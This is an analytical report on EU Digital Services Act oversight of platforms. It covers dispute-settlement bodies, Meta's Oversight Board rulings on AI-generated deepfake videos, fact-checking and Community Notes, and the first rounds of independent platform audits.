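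User Rights has the same problem. It decided 66% of disputes about restricted content where it expected the platform to supply the material on the basis of missing information, nearly always in the user's favour. A high rate of default decisions is better evidence of poor cooperation than of poor moderation, and regulators could treat it that way when they assess whether a platform has acted in good faith.

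### Near 90% at TikTok, about 13% at Meta

User Rights found against the platform in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded in 2025, and in 72.1% of those where it carried out a substantive legal review. These figures come from an article by Eder and colleagues. Two of the five authors work for User Rights, and the other three work for Tremau, which sells software and advice on content moderation. Both organisations stand to gain if platforms take dispute settlement more seriously, as the article recommends.

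The article also reports that the final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation 64.9% of the time overall, close to 90% at TikTok and only about 13% at Meta. This measure is broader than an implementation rate because it includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, which then had nothing to do, and "immediate remedies", in which a platform reverses its decision at the start of the proceedings, before User Rights has ruled.

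A second measure, which leaves out the cases that platforms won, counts how often users got what they wanted: 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta. By both measures, users had a good chance of a result when they complained about TikTok and very little chance when they complained about Facebook or Instagram.

The Appeals Centre's early data suggest the same about Meta. By the end of August 2025, the Appeals Centre had overturned roughly 1,000 of Meta's decisions, and Meta had implemented around 100 of those rulings, or about a tenth. That was about half of the rulings to which it had replied. Some rulings were only days old, and Meta may have implemented them later. TikTok had also implemented half of the rulings to which it had replied, but it had replied to only 20.

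HateAid's experience with Meta was better at first. Instagram and TikTok implemented every decision that User Rights made on HateAid's cases in 2024. HateAid's lawyers had selected posts that were very likely illegal. Unlike in a dispute over whether a joke broke Instagram's rules, a platform risks legal liability if it knowingly leaves such a post up.

More recently, the Appeals Centre sent platforms over 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' disputes over reported hate speech, and knew of only a handful that had been carried out. The platforms rejected the others or didn't reply. The Appeals Centre still doesn't receive consistent information about what happens after it rules, so it can't calculate an implementation rate for its whole caseload.

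The figures that platforms must publish aren't always reliable. X reported that it had received no disputes from these bodies between October 2024 and March 2025. HateAid had filed two against X in that period, and ADROIT, a dispute body in Malta, told HateAid that it had passed one of them on to X.

Very large services have another reason to comply with dispute bodies' decisions. Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, notes that Article 35 lists carrying out these decisions among the ways to reduce the risks a service poses. An auditor or the Commission could therefore ask a platform why it ignored hundreds of decisions about the same kind of content, even though none of them was binding.

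### The newsreader video

In March 2026 International Media Support (IMS), a non-profit that supports independent media, brought the Appeals Centre a dispute about a TikTok video of a newsreader talking about Russian missile attacks on Ukraine. Whoever posted the video had added an artificial voiceover and used AI to match the presenter's lips to the new words. TikTok had left the video up, but IMS argued that it broke the platform's rules on misinformation.

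The Appeals Centre overturned that decision under a different rule, TikTok's policy on AI-generated content. It reasoned that the video used a trusted news source to mislead people on a matter of public importance. Its procedures allow reviewers to rely on any of the platform's policies, not only the one in dispute.

The switch may have mattered, because the Appeals Centre sided with the user in only 31% of the disputes it reviewed about alleged misinformation left online (96 of 310). Reviewers applying a misinformation rule often have to decide whether a claim about a war is false, but under the rule on AI-generated content they could rely on the fact that the presenter had never said those words.

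In mid-April TikTok had not carried out the decision, and the video was still online. The case shows the weakness of non-binding review, since an independent reviewer had applied TikTok's own policy, found a clear breach and told both sides. But one case can't show how TikTok usually treats such rulings, especially since TikTok followed most of User Rights' recommendations.

Although the dispute moved quickly by the Appeals Centre's standards, even full compliance would have come late, because news videos usually attract most of their viewers within days. IMS had also seen a significant number of similar AI-generated videos about the war. A ruling covers only the video in dispute, so removing each of the others would take a separate dispute unless TikTok used the ruling to search for them itself.

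This is the only case study in the Appeals Centre's 2026 report that involves AI-generated content, and the report's statistics have no category for such content. Some deepfakes are probably counted under fraud and scams, which the Appeals Centre began to cover in December 2025. It overturned 36 of the first 45 platform decisions to leave suspected scams online, the highest rate for any type of content. User Rights publishes anonymised decisions, which researchers could search for further AI cases. The figures from Eder and colleagues do not include the number of such cases or their outcomes.

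The Appeals Centre also excludes many victims of deepfakes, because it doesn't accept disputes about impersonation. Suppose someone makes an AI video of a teacher and posts it from an account in her name. If Instagram rejects her report under its impersonation rules, she can't take the dispute to the Appeals Centre, but she could go to User Rights if the video is illegal, for example because it defames her.

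### Who pays, and who picks the reviewer

Users pay nothing or a nominal fee. Appeals Centre Europe first charged €5 and refunded it to users who won, according to its *Rules of Procedure*. It has since dropped the charge. Platforms pay a fee for each dispute. If the user wins, the platform must also refund the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, it can't recover its fee from the user unless the user clearly acted in bad faith. The platform's fee must not exceed the dispute body's costs, under the text published by the Council of the EU.

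These rules make even small matters worth disputing, but they also make weak disputes almost free. CCIA Europe fears large numbers of unfounded or repeated complaints and suggests a small fee, refunded if the user's claim is legitimate, much like the Appeals Centre's old €5 fee. A €5 fee would cost an individual very little, but Vigilia Tech, a non-profit that disputed hundreds of racist posts after a single football match in March 2026, would have had to pay €1,500 in advance for every 300 posts. By the time of its report, the Appeals Centre had reviewed 20 of these disputes and sided with Vigilia Tech in all of them.

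Letting users choose the dispute body creates a more serious conflict of interest. A body earns more when it receives more disputes, and users have good reason to prefer one that usually agrees with them. A body that wanted to grow could lean towards users, and the platform would have to pay for the result. The cap on fees limits how much the body could gain, but a body funded by fees still needs enough cases to pay its staff. Lawyers call seeking out a sympathetic reviewer forum-shopping, and CCIA Europe wants a framework to keep decisions consistent across bodies.

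The Appeals Centre's reviewed decisions show little sign of this bias. It sided with platforms in about two-thirds of the suspensions it could examine, and in all 19 disputes over platforms' decisions to leave up posts about restricted goods, such as drugs. The Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, also found in its *Information Note re the decision to certify the Appeals Centre Europe* (2025) that the Centre's staff pay does not depend on the number of disputes or their outcome.

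HateAid's test suggests that users currently have more practical reasons to choose carefully, since speed and scope alone would have justified picking User Rights. User Rights confirmed that the content was illegal in every case it closed for HateAid. RTR, an Austrian body, decided one of HateAid's 14 cases, and ADROIT decided none of 11, although some had been open for more than ten months. HateAid sent the Appeals Centre only two cases because the Centre doesn't rule on illegality.

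HateAid's results can't show whether User Rights is also more generous than the others, because each body received different cases. Coordinators could test this by giving all nine bodies the same sample of posts and comparing their decisions. Users can't do this themselves, because the Appeals Centre won't take a dispute that is already before another body. CCIA Europe and HateAid both want more consistent standards, though they disagree about much else. In June 2026, platforms, dispute bodies, regulators and the Commission were still discussing recommended practices.

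The payment rules also let platforms save money by making fewer mistakes or correcting them early. Before reviewing a case, User Rights shows the platform the user's explanation, and immediate remedies made up 35.8% of its completed cases. Immediate remedies settled more than half of the disputes at one platform but only about 2% at another.

But a platform can also save money by keeping people from hearing about dispute bodies. In August 2025, 36% of the people who answered the Appeals Centre's survey had learned of it from a platform. For users who had reported a post, TikTok mentioned dispute bodies in small grey text at the bottom of the screen. The Appeals Centre knew of no mention of them in YouTube's complaint process. It had received 343 eligible disputes about YouTube and 1,828 about Facebook, although it had covered both platforms for the same period, and it believes that the difference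 in publicity was a major cause of the gap.

### A start-up grant from Meta's trust

The money for the Appeals Centre's start-up grant came originally from Meta, one of the companies it judges. The Oversight Board Trust, which Meta set up to fund its Oversight Board, made the grant. When the Appeals Centre applied for certification, all three of its non-executive directors were also trustees of that trust. Hughes had previously been the Oversight Board's founding director.

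Coimisiún na Meán certified the Appeals Centre on 26 September 2024 for five years. It was satisfied that Meta had given up control of the trust's assets, and that the trust could neither withdraw its grant to the Centre nor renew it. As a funder, the trust therefore has little power over the Centre. Coimisiún na Meán also found that neither directors nor platforms could interfere in individual cases.

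The directors were a weaker point. In early 2025 one of the three left and three people with no ties to social media companies joined, giving the newcomers a majority. In an explanation published that May, the coordinator said it was satisfied that the Appeals Centre operated independently of the trust "following the appointment of the new Non-Executive Directors". By then the Appeals Centre had been accepting disputes for months. The coordinator would have done better to require an independent majority before the first case.

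The results don't suggest that the Appeals Centre favours Meta. In disputes about content left online, it overturned 71% of Instagram's decisions and 55% of Facebook's, compared with 63% of TikTok's and 53% of YouTube's. For removed content, the rates were 47% for Instagram, 55% for Facebook and 49% for TikTok. The mix of cases differs between platforms, so these figures can't rule out a small bias, but a large one would probably be visible. The Appeals Centre has also publicly criticised Meta for not supplying content about suspended accounts.

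The Appeals Centre will depend more on Meta for income once the grant runs out. Facebook and Instagram account for about 82% of its eligible disputes, so most of its fees will presumably come from Meta. Users choose the dispute body, but Meta decides how prominently Facebook and Instagram mention that choice. A less visible link would mean fewer disputes and less income for the Appeals Centre. The DSA requires this information to be easy to find, clear and user-friendly. If regulators also specified where it must appear, Meta would lose most of that influence.

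## Meta's Oversight Board and its paid fact-checkers

The trust that gave Appeals Centre Europe its start-up grant exists mainly to fund the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who have reviewed Meta's moderation decisions since 2020. Unlike the DSA's dispute bodies, the Board can issue binding rulings on individual posts, but its power comes from Meta's promise rather than from law. Meta also pays professional fact-checkers to rate posts, under contracts it can end, as it did in the United States in 2025. Both the Board and the fact-checkers have dealt with AI-generated videos, so much of the evidence about them directly concerns such content.

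### Binding rulings, optional recommendations

A user who disagrees with Meta about a post, their own or someone else's, can appeal to the Board after going through Meta's internal appeals. Meta can also refer cases, and the Board chooses which cases to take. Five members decide each case, and a majority of the full Board must approve the result, according to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*. The Board had 20 members in July (Oversight Board, 2026).

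A Board ruling covers the post in dispute. Meta also promises to act on identical content in the same context when technically possible, according to its *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026). The Board can add recommendations about Meta's rules and systems. These matter far more than rulings for the billions of posts the Board never sees. Meta must respond to the recommendations within 60 days but may refuse them.

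Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust and can't take the money back. The company put in $130 million in 2019 and later promised another $150 million, according to the Oversight Board. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that in 2024 the company committed at least $30 million a year for three years. Such a trust protects members from losing their budget over one unwelcome ruling, but not from running low on money and needing more.

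In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cited unnamed sources who said that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly, planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Meta had also been referring fewer cases and policy questions. In May, the Board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta would fund the Board through 2028. The announcement gave no amount, but MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* cited a Reuters figure of $13 million. That is less than half of what Meta had promised for a single year in 2024, though it adds to whatever the trust still holds.

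Estimates of how many recommendations Meta carries out vary by source and counting method. Meta's own figure of 80% includes recommendations it is only exploring, while MediaPost reports that the company implemented about 75% of the more than 300 it received between 2020 and 2025. Meta's appendix for the second half of 2025 marks 21 of the 89 recommendations it lists as complete, but it omits most of the 326 that Meta had answered, so this is not an overall implementation rate either. All these figures cover content moderation in general and give a small change to a notification the same weight as a new policy on deepfakes.

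### The Haifa video

On 15 June 2025, two days into a war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers posted a video of ruined buildings and smoke, overlaid with the text "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". The page claimed to be a news source, but the person posting was in the Philippines and the video was AI-generated. The post received more than 700,000 views.

Six users reported the post a total of nine times, but Meta's software did not send it to a human reviewer. A separate program flagged it as possible misinformation and put it in the fact-checkers' queue the same day, but they never reviewed it. Meta's software regularly flags more posts than fact-checkers can review. Several commenters pointed out that the video was AI-generated, but comments don't trigger a label.

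Agence France-Presse (AFP), a news agency with a large fact-checking team, had already found that a very similar TikTok video was false and AI-generated. Meta can copy a fact-checker's rating only to posts that are identical or nearly identical to the one rated. The Board suspects that the text added to the Facebook version prevented a match. Hash lists of child abuse images have a similar weakness.

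A user who had reported the video appealed to the Board, which accepted the case on 18 November 2025 (Meta, *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict*, 2025). Meta then confirmed that it would leave the post up. Its rules require it to remove misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm, and Meta said that none of its outside partners had warned it about this video.

The Board agreed that the post did not have to come down, but called Meta's reliance on its partners unacceptable. Many partners had told the Board that Meta was responding to them less than before, partly because it had cut its teams. Outside partners can improve oversight by telling a platform about risks it has missed. Here Meta treated their silence as a reason not to assess the risk itself, although the post had gone viral, several users had reported it, and Meta's own software had flagged it.

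### Why none of Meta's three labels applied

The Board found that Meta should have labelled the video. Meta has three labels for AI-generated or digitally altered content, each with its own conditions.

| Label | What it covers | How a post gets it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Info | AI-generated content in general | Automatically for still images whose metadata identifies them as AI-made; for video and audio, if the user discloses it or Meta's policy staff step in |
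| High Risk | Digitally made or altered content that is particularly likely to deceive the public about something important | Only from Meta's policy staff, after someone has passed the post up to them |
| High Risk AI | The same, with reliable signs that AI was used | Only from Meta's policy staff, after someone has passed the post up to them |

The Haifa video couldn't get the first label automatically because it was a video, and the user had not disclosed the use of AI, which was unlikely from a page posing as a news outlet. It couldn't get either of the other labels because nobody had referred it to the policy staff. They examined it only after the Board had taken the case, and decided that too much time had passed for a label to matter. Yet the Board's own search had found several unlabelled versions of the video on Meta's platforms weeks after the post.

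Under this system, the most serious labels are the hardest to get. An AI-made picture of a cat can receive an AI Info label within seconds, but a fake video of a city under attack needs a human decision, and Meta's software may never send it for review. The labels also do little to stop a video from spreading. People who try to reshare a post with a High Risk label may see a warning, but Meta does not show the post to fewer people. Some Board members thought Meta should limit the reach of such posts during a war.

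In an earlier Board case, about 100,000 users saw a manipulated video that paired protest footage with chants supporting Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, as Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* reports. Fact-checkers had that video in their queue too, but did not review it. The Board said Meta should have used a High Risk label and asked it to publish a full description of all three labels. At the time of the Haifa ruling, the only detailed public description was still the one in the Board's own decisions.

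### What the Board's questions uncovered

The page looked suspicious, so the Board asked Meta who was behind it. Meta, which had taken no action against the page or its accounts until then, investigated and permanently disabled the accounts of three administrators. One administrator had misrepresented their identity, another's account belonged to the same person or organisation as an account Meta had already disabled, and the third had broken rules against artificially increasing engagement. The page disappeared with the accounts, and so did the video. Until then it had been eligible to earn money through Stars, a programme that lets viewers pay creators.

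The Board's questions therefore achieved more than its binding ruling, though the benefit was limited to one page. By the time the Board ordered a High Risk AI label, the post was gone. This is also one of the few cases in which it is fairly clear what would have happened without the Board. Meta had left the page alone for five months, despite nine user reports and extra resources for the conflict, and acted only when the Board asked about it.

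The ruling also came late. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content* dates it to 10 March 2026, 268 days after the post. The Board took the case on day 156 and needed another 112 days to decide it. The war had ended in a ceasefire on day nine. The Board has a faster procedure for urgent cases, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, but even a rapid review can't help much if the appeal arrives after most viewers have already seen the video.

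The ruling's lasting value therefore depends on its seven recommendations. The Board asked Meta to write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content, explain the penalties for failing to disclose it, and look for dangerous misinformation in a crisis without waiting for partners. It also asked Meta to attach Content Credentials and invisible watermarks to everything its AI tools make, show users provenance information, invest in better detection, and apply the two High Risk labels much more often.

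For each recommendation, the Board specified what would count as implementing it. On labels, for example, Meta would have to report how many High Risk labels it applied in each quarter of 2026. This makes it harder for Meta to claim it has implemented a recommendation after only a token change. A count of labels would not show how many misleading videos did not get one, but the Board accepted this limitation so that Meta could not use it as a reason to publish nothing.

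### The councillor and the campaigner

The Board ruled on two more deepfake cases on 17 September 2026, both about women in public life. The first concerned a video posted in November 2025 that falsely showed a Labour councillor in Scotland saying that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. The councillor and another user reported the video and appealed when it stayed up, but no human at Meta reviewed it at either stage, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026).

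When the Board took the case, Meta argued in its *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) that the words were not hate speech because they concerned some refugees, not refugees in general. It added that its rule against unwanted manipulated images does not protect adult public figures, and that the video did not merit an AI label because it seemed intended as comedy.

A majority of the Board ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes. A minority thought the real target was the politician and her supposed views, which would make the video political speech, subject to a higher threshold for removal.

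The Board's reasoning gives politicians less protection than the result suggests. The majority would not have removed the video merely for attributing false words to the councillor. If the deepfake had shown her promising to double council tax, the same reasoning would have led to a High Risk AI label at most. Some members preferred the milder AI Info label, while others would have removed the video as misinformation, partly because Meta applies so few labels in practice. Independent reviewers with the same video and rules thus reached three different conclusions, so some inconsistency in Meta's own decisions is probably unavoidable.

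Meta's argument about comedy is weaker. EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checking organisations, addressed it in a comment on another Board case, about an AI-generated video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar. EFCSN argued that a label doesn't spoil a joke, and that mocking opponents is one of the most effective ways to campaign. It wants Meta to label any content with a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public, not only content with a "particularly high risk". This lower threshold would cover many more videos, including some whose makers never meant to deceive, but a label restricts speech much less than removal does.

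The second September ruling concerned a young Muslim woman who had given a news interview as a volunteer for a women's health campaign. Someone altered the footage so that she introduced herself as a newly appointed health official, exercised in a gym and gave diet advice while eating junk food. Meta left the video up. Its rule on manipulated images can protect private adults, but Meta said the rule does not cover invented actions or conduct, and that the video did not insult her appearance.

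The Board ordered Meta to remove this video too. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, quotes the Board's co-chair Pamela San Martin as saying that people increasingly use deepfakes "to harass and silence women from engaging in public discourse". The case shows a strange gap in Meta's rules, since a deepfake can humiliate someone precisely by showing her doing things she never did.

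The Board made nine recommendations across the two cases. In the councillor's case, it called for High Risk labels in more situations, measures to slow the spread of deceptive AI content, heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly post it, and more data on when Meta applies labels. Bell (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* that the Board also wants Meta to prioritise AI-generated content that users report. This could have helped with the Haifa and councillor videos, since users reported both but their reports never reached a human. Moon (2026) reports in *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more* that the Board had already asked in June for easier reporting of sexualised deepfakes.

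Meta welcomed the ruling on the campaigner and promised to comply within seven days. It promised only to review the recommendations and then reply. Its page on the case still had no reply on 23 October, though the 60 days allowed for one ran until mid-November.

The 60 days for the March recommendations ended on 9 May. At the time of the Haifa ruling, WITNESS said Meta's response would decide whether the ruling had any real impact. There was little sign of change by late May, when Meta was still defending its decision not to label the councillor's video. In September the Board again asked Meta to use High Risk labels more widely and to provide data about them.

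### Fact-checkers on a contract

Outside the United States, fact-checkers can reduce a post's reach, which Meta's labels can't do. When they rate a post "false" or "altered", Meta adds their finding to the post and may show the post to fewer people. They can choose posts themselves as well as review those in the queue. If they had rated the Haifa video, they would probably have limited its spread much sooner than the Board could have.

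But the fact-checkers depend on Meta for more than their pay. Meta's software fills their queue of posts to review, and Meta decides how widely each rating applies. During the war, Meta classed the conflict as a "Trending Event" to help fact-checkers find viral false claims, and they published several checks before the ceasefire. Meta had fact-checkers in Israel and the Philippines, but none in Iran. The Board has repeatedly asked Meta to give fact-checkers enough resources and clearer guidance on which posts from conflicts to check first.

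AI-generated content has added to fact-checkers' work. A survey by the European Digital Media Observatory, cited by EFCSN, found that 20% of fact-checking articles in Europe in December 2025 dealt with AI-related content, a record. Fact-checkers ignore much of what they see. Before the 2026 Hungarian election, for example, the site Lakmusz generally left obvious AI videos alone, because debunking something such as an imaginary war scene would have wasted its time. EFCSN wants platforms to label such content automatically so that fact-checkers can concentrate on convincing fakes, but it concedes that no tool can yet do this reliably.

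In January 2025, as part of a wider policy overhaul, Meta announced that it would end its paid fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that earlier moderation efforts had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship", but the company gave no error rates, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). The Board criticised the overhaul that April and made 17 recommendations, but it could not reverse the changes because its binding power covers only individual posts.

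The fact-checkers therefore had much less protection than the Board. Money already in the trust will pay for the Board's work whatever Meta thinks of it, while Meta could stop paying American fact-checkers. This gives fact-checkers a reason to avoid upsetting the company, although nothing in the Haifa case suggests that they did. They had too much work in that case, and Meta could have eased the load by paying for more fact-checking.

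Community Notes removes that financial dependence because its contributors are volunteers. A note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. This makes it difficult for one political camp to control the notes, but a correct note can remain invisible until it has enough ratings. Comments under the Haifa video show that ordinary users can recognise a fake, but not that they would have written a note and agreed on it before the video had received most of its views.

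Notes may also depend on the professional fact-checkers they replace. Someone writing a note about the Haifa video could have linked to AFP's check, which gave readers more evidence than a stranger's opinion would. If platforms stop paying for such checks, volunteers will have fewer to cite. Notes also apply only to public, unpaid posts, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), so they can't correct the deepfake investment ads that trusted flaggers often report.

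The Oversight Board (2026) reports that Meta has asked it for advice on expanding Community Notes beyond the United States and has tested the program in 16 Latin American countries. Judging whether notes can replace fact-checkers would require Meta to publish the share of misleading AI-generated posts that receive a visible note, the number of views those posts get before the note appears, and the same figures for fact-checks.

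### Is the Board window dressing?

One argument that the Board is window dressing is that it rules on only a tiny share of posts, usually long after most people have seen them, while Meta can cite it as proof that the company accepts outside scrutiny. Carozza's funding announcement praised "Meta's leadership" in supporting a level of independent scrutiny that other companies have not yet embraced, which is the kind of publicity a company might fund a board to get. The Board has admitted frustrations in its five-year report, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*.

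However, the evidence in this section shows that the Board is not purely decorative. Outsiders know how Meta's three labels work because the Board asked Meta about them. An earlier Board case, about an alleged recording of a plot to rig elections in Iraqi Kurdistan, revealed that Meta could automatically label only still images. Meta answered all of the Board's questions in the Haifa case, whereas the Appeals Centre often can't get Meta to send it the disputed post. The Board also overturned Meta's decision in all three deepfake cases described here, which suggests that its funding has not made it lenient.

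Meta has also changed some of its practices. Following the Board's guidance, it began giving users more specific notices when it removes their content after a government report. Turner says that over one year the share of users notified rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram, and that it is now close to 100% for content restricted under local law. These are Meta's own figures and don't concern AI. On deepfakes, the clearest results so far are the information the Board obtained, the disabled accounts and two removal orders. The Board cannot force Meta to adopt its more ambitious proposals, which would require the company to spend money on detection or show popular posts to fewer people.

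The Board's greatest weakness is that one company pays for it and can let it run out of money. According to Platformer, one option discussed in April was for the trust to break with Meta and set up a new body to do similar work for other platforms. Funding from several companies would make the new body less dependent on any one of them. But having to win clients would also give it a new reason to go easy on them, and each client would have to agree, as Meta has, to accept binding rulings and answer the body's questions.

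## Yearly audits of large platforms under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the DSA requires a very large service to answer its yearly auditor's questions and give the auditor access to its data, software, staff and premises. Meta's Oversight Board, by contrast, relied on Meta's promise to answer its questions when it looked into how the company labels deepfakes. The evidence so far is about content moderation and advertising in general, but platforms use many of the same systems for AI-generated posts.

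### The platform hires and pays

The service chooses and pays its own auditor. The audit covers the service's duties under Chapter III of the DSA, such as answering notices and assessing risks, along with any official codes of conduct the service has signed.

*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) explains the rules meant to keep auditors independent. Their fees can't depend on the result, and neither the auditor nor any company in its network may have sold the service anything other than audits in the previous 12 months. An auditor can't work for the same service for more than ten years in a row. Auditors also need proven expertise in risk management and the relevant technology, which few organisations have. The rules set no minimum term, so a service can drop its auditor after a year.

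The Commission's delegated regulation, which is easier to amend than the DSA itself, requires auditors to reach "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of certainty. They need enough evidence to state that the service complies, whereas the weaker standard of "limited assurance" would only require them to state that they had found no sign of a serious error.

For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" (the service complies but could improve) or "negative". One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor that can't get enough evidence gives no conclusion and explains why. If the result is anything less than positive, the service has one month to report how it will carry out the recommendations, or to justify rejecting them and propose alternatives. It must publish the audit within three months of receiving it, but may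 remove sensitive information.

### How EY audited Facebook's label for paid posts

Article 26(2) requires platforms to let users declare that a post is advertising, such as an influencer's paid recommendation, and to show that declaration clearly to viewers. Meta's AI Info label for videos also relies on disclosure by users, since it normally appears only if the person posting discloses the use of AI. Annabell's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors checked the advertising duty on eight platforms. Facebook's auditor was EY, one of the "Big Four" accounting firms.

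The law doesn't specify how prominent the label must be or where the option to add it must appear. EY reviewed Meta's own definition of when users have to declare a post. Annabell's research had found that this definition misses some situations in which EU consumer law requires disclosure.

EY then asked Meta's staff how the system worked, inspected places on Facebook where users can label a post, and checked a sample of paid posts for the words "Paid Partnership". It also checked the label's translations. It did not say how large the sample was or how it had chosen the posts.

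EY's conclusion was "positive with comments". Every place it inspected offered the option, but Meta had no complete list of such places. EY recommended that Meta create one and review it regularly, and Meta promised to do so by the end of 2024.

The recommendation was sensible, and someone without inside access could hardly have known that the list was missing. But the audit included no estimate of how many paid posts on Facebook carry no label. Article 26(2) doesn't require one, because a platform only has to provide the tool and display the declaration. Facebook could therefore comply fully even if most of these unlabelled posts stayed unlabelled.

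The audit reports also disclose other internal benchmarks. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* reports that Facebook considers 72 hours a timely response to a user's complaint. Facebook blocks people who repeatedly post plainly illegal content only after seven violations in a year, and then for just 24 hours. It had set no time limit for trusted flaggers' notices.

### 19 reports in 2024, 23 in 2025

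The first 19 audit reports appeared in late 2024. According to Albert in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, three of the Big Four accounting firms wrote 17 of them. EY wrote ten, including those on all of Meta's and Google's services, while Deloitte wrote four and KPMG three. X chose FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia chose Holistic AI. Zornetta notes that many of the accounting firms already had business relationships with the platforms they audited.

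Only Wikipedia received no negative conclusions in the 2024 audits, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025). The number of reports rose to 23 in 2025. The shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX also had to undergo audits but had not published their reports by December (Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*).

The figures below come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG earns money from these audits, so it has an interest in showing that they lead to improvement, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports.

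| Result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive, with or without comments | 1 | 2 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinion is a poor guide to how well a service complied, because a single failure makes it negative. In Zornetta's table for 2024, Apple's App Store complied with 77 of 81 duties and Booking.com with 33 of 80, yet both are rated negative. Compact's *From regulation to reality* points out that "negative" covers both outright failures and cases in which a service complied except on specific points. Zornetta counts partial failures separately, and about half of the services in her table have no outright failures.

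The fall in negative conclusions on individual duties is more encouraging, but it overstates the progress, partly because four of the services in the 2025 figures were new. The percentages also leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so the average improves whenever a duty moves from "negative" to "no conclusion", as happened at X.

Wikipedia went from the only service with no negative conclusions to the one with the highest share of them, although it kept the same auditor, Holistic AI. Part of the change may come from KPMG's method, which took Holistic AI's single conclusion on each article of the law and counted it against every duty in that article. Wikipedia may also have complied less, or Holistic AI may have become stricter, but the totals can't separate these explanations.

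The results for particular duties are more useful. The share of platforms that received a negative conclusion on handling trusted flaggers' notices first rose from zero in 2024 to 23% in 2025. Auditors found that some platforms had no procedure for these notices or lacked the technical means to recognise them. These findings support the flaggers' complaints and suggest a cause that they couldn't have seen from outside. Auditors also found that many of the messages platforms send about moderation decisions didn't mention dispute bodies. Platforms most often failed in their duty to tell people promptly what had been decided about their notice and how they could challenge it, with 43% of conclusions on this duty negative.

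A third round of reports followed in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library of these reports that people can search through an AI assistant, with page references to the originals. Reports on ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox will come later because the Commission designated them only in August 2026, as Peers notes.

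### What the auditors left untested

Holznagel finds five faults in the first audits. Auditors skipped duties that the Commission was investigating, avoided interpreting the law, did little testing, reviewed how platforms had assessed risks but did not assess the risks themselves, and refrained from judging algorithms.

In 2024 EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG skipped six of TikTok's. The European Contact Group, whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors to do this in many cases, arguing that the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. Albert suggests that firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Missing evidence could justify withholding a positive conclusion, but it is a poor reason not to run the tests and publish the results. EY said that Meta had cooperated fully. Holznagel sees nothing in Article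 37 that allows auditors to leave these duties out of an audit, and by late 2025 the Commission had not formally addressed the practice.

EY's contract with Meta states that EY will not give "opinions of legal interpretation", and EY's report leaves it to Meta to define ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no place in the Facebook audit where EY explained why one of Meta's definitions was inadequate. This affected the audit of Article 38, which requires platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's version did not stay on, but EY didn't mention the problem.

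The auditors' tests were often small. To check that Facebook confirms receipt of notices, EY reported inspecting "a submission". Under an earlier German law, testers sent platforms a large number of notices and watched how they responded. Indicator's journalists also tested a far larger sample of posts, without an auditor's access.

In its audit of YouTube, EY inspected the scores YouTube gave various risks, but it apparently formed no view of its own on how serious those risks were. It also declined to give an opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements.

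*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors tested algorithms at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in 2024. One of the duties audited was to let users change how the platform recommends posts. At YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the settings, but gave no measure of the difference. At Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the setting existed and was easy to find. At TikTok, KPMG admitted that it couldn't tell whether the settings had worked throughout the year. TikTok received a negative conclusion, while the other three passed. This gives auditors an incentive not to disclose the limits of their tests, since the auditor that did so produced the worst result for its client.

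Platforms also may not show ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" are under 18. For Facebook and Instagram, EY interpreted this as referring to the age users had entered themselves. A 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would therefore not have counted as a child in the audit. Solarova and colleagues used only the published versions of the reports, so the auditors may have done more than those versions describe.

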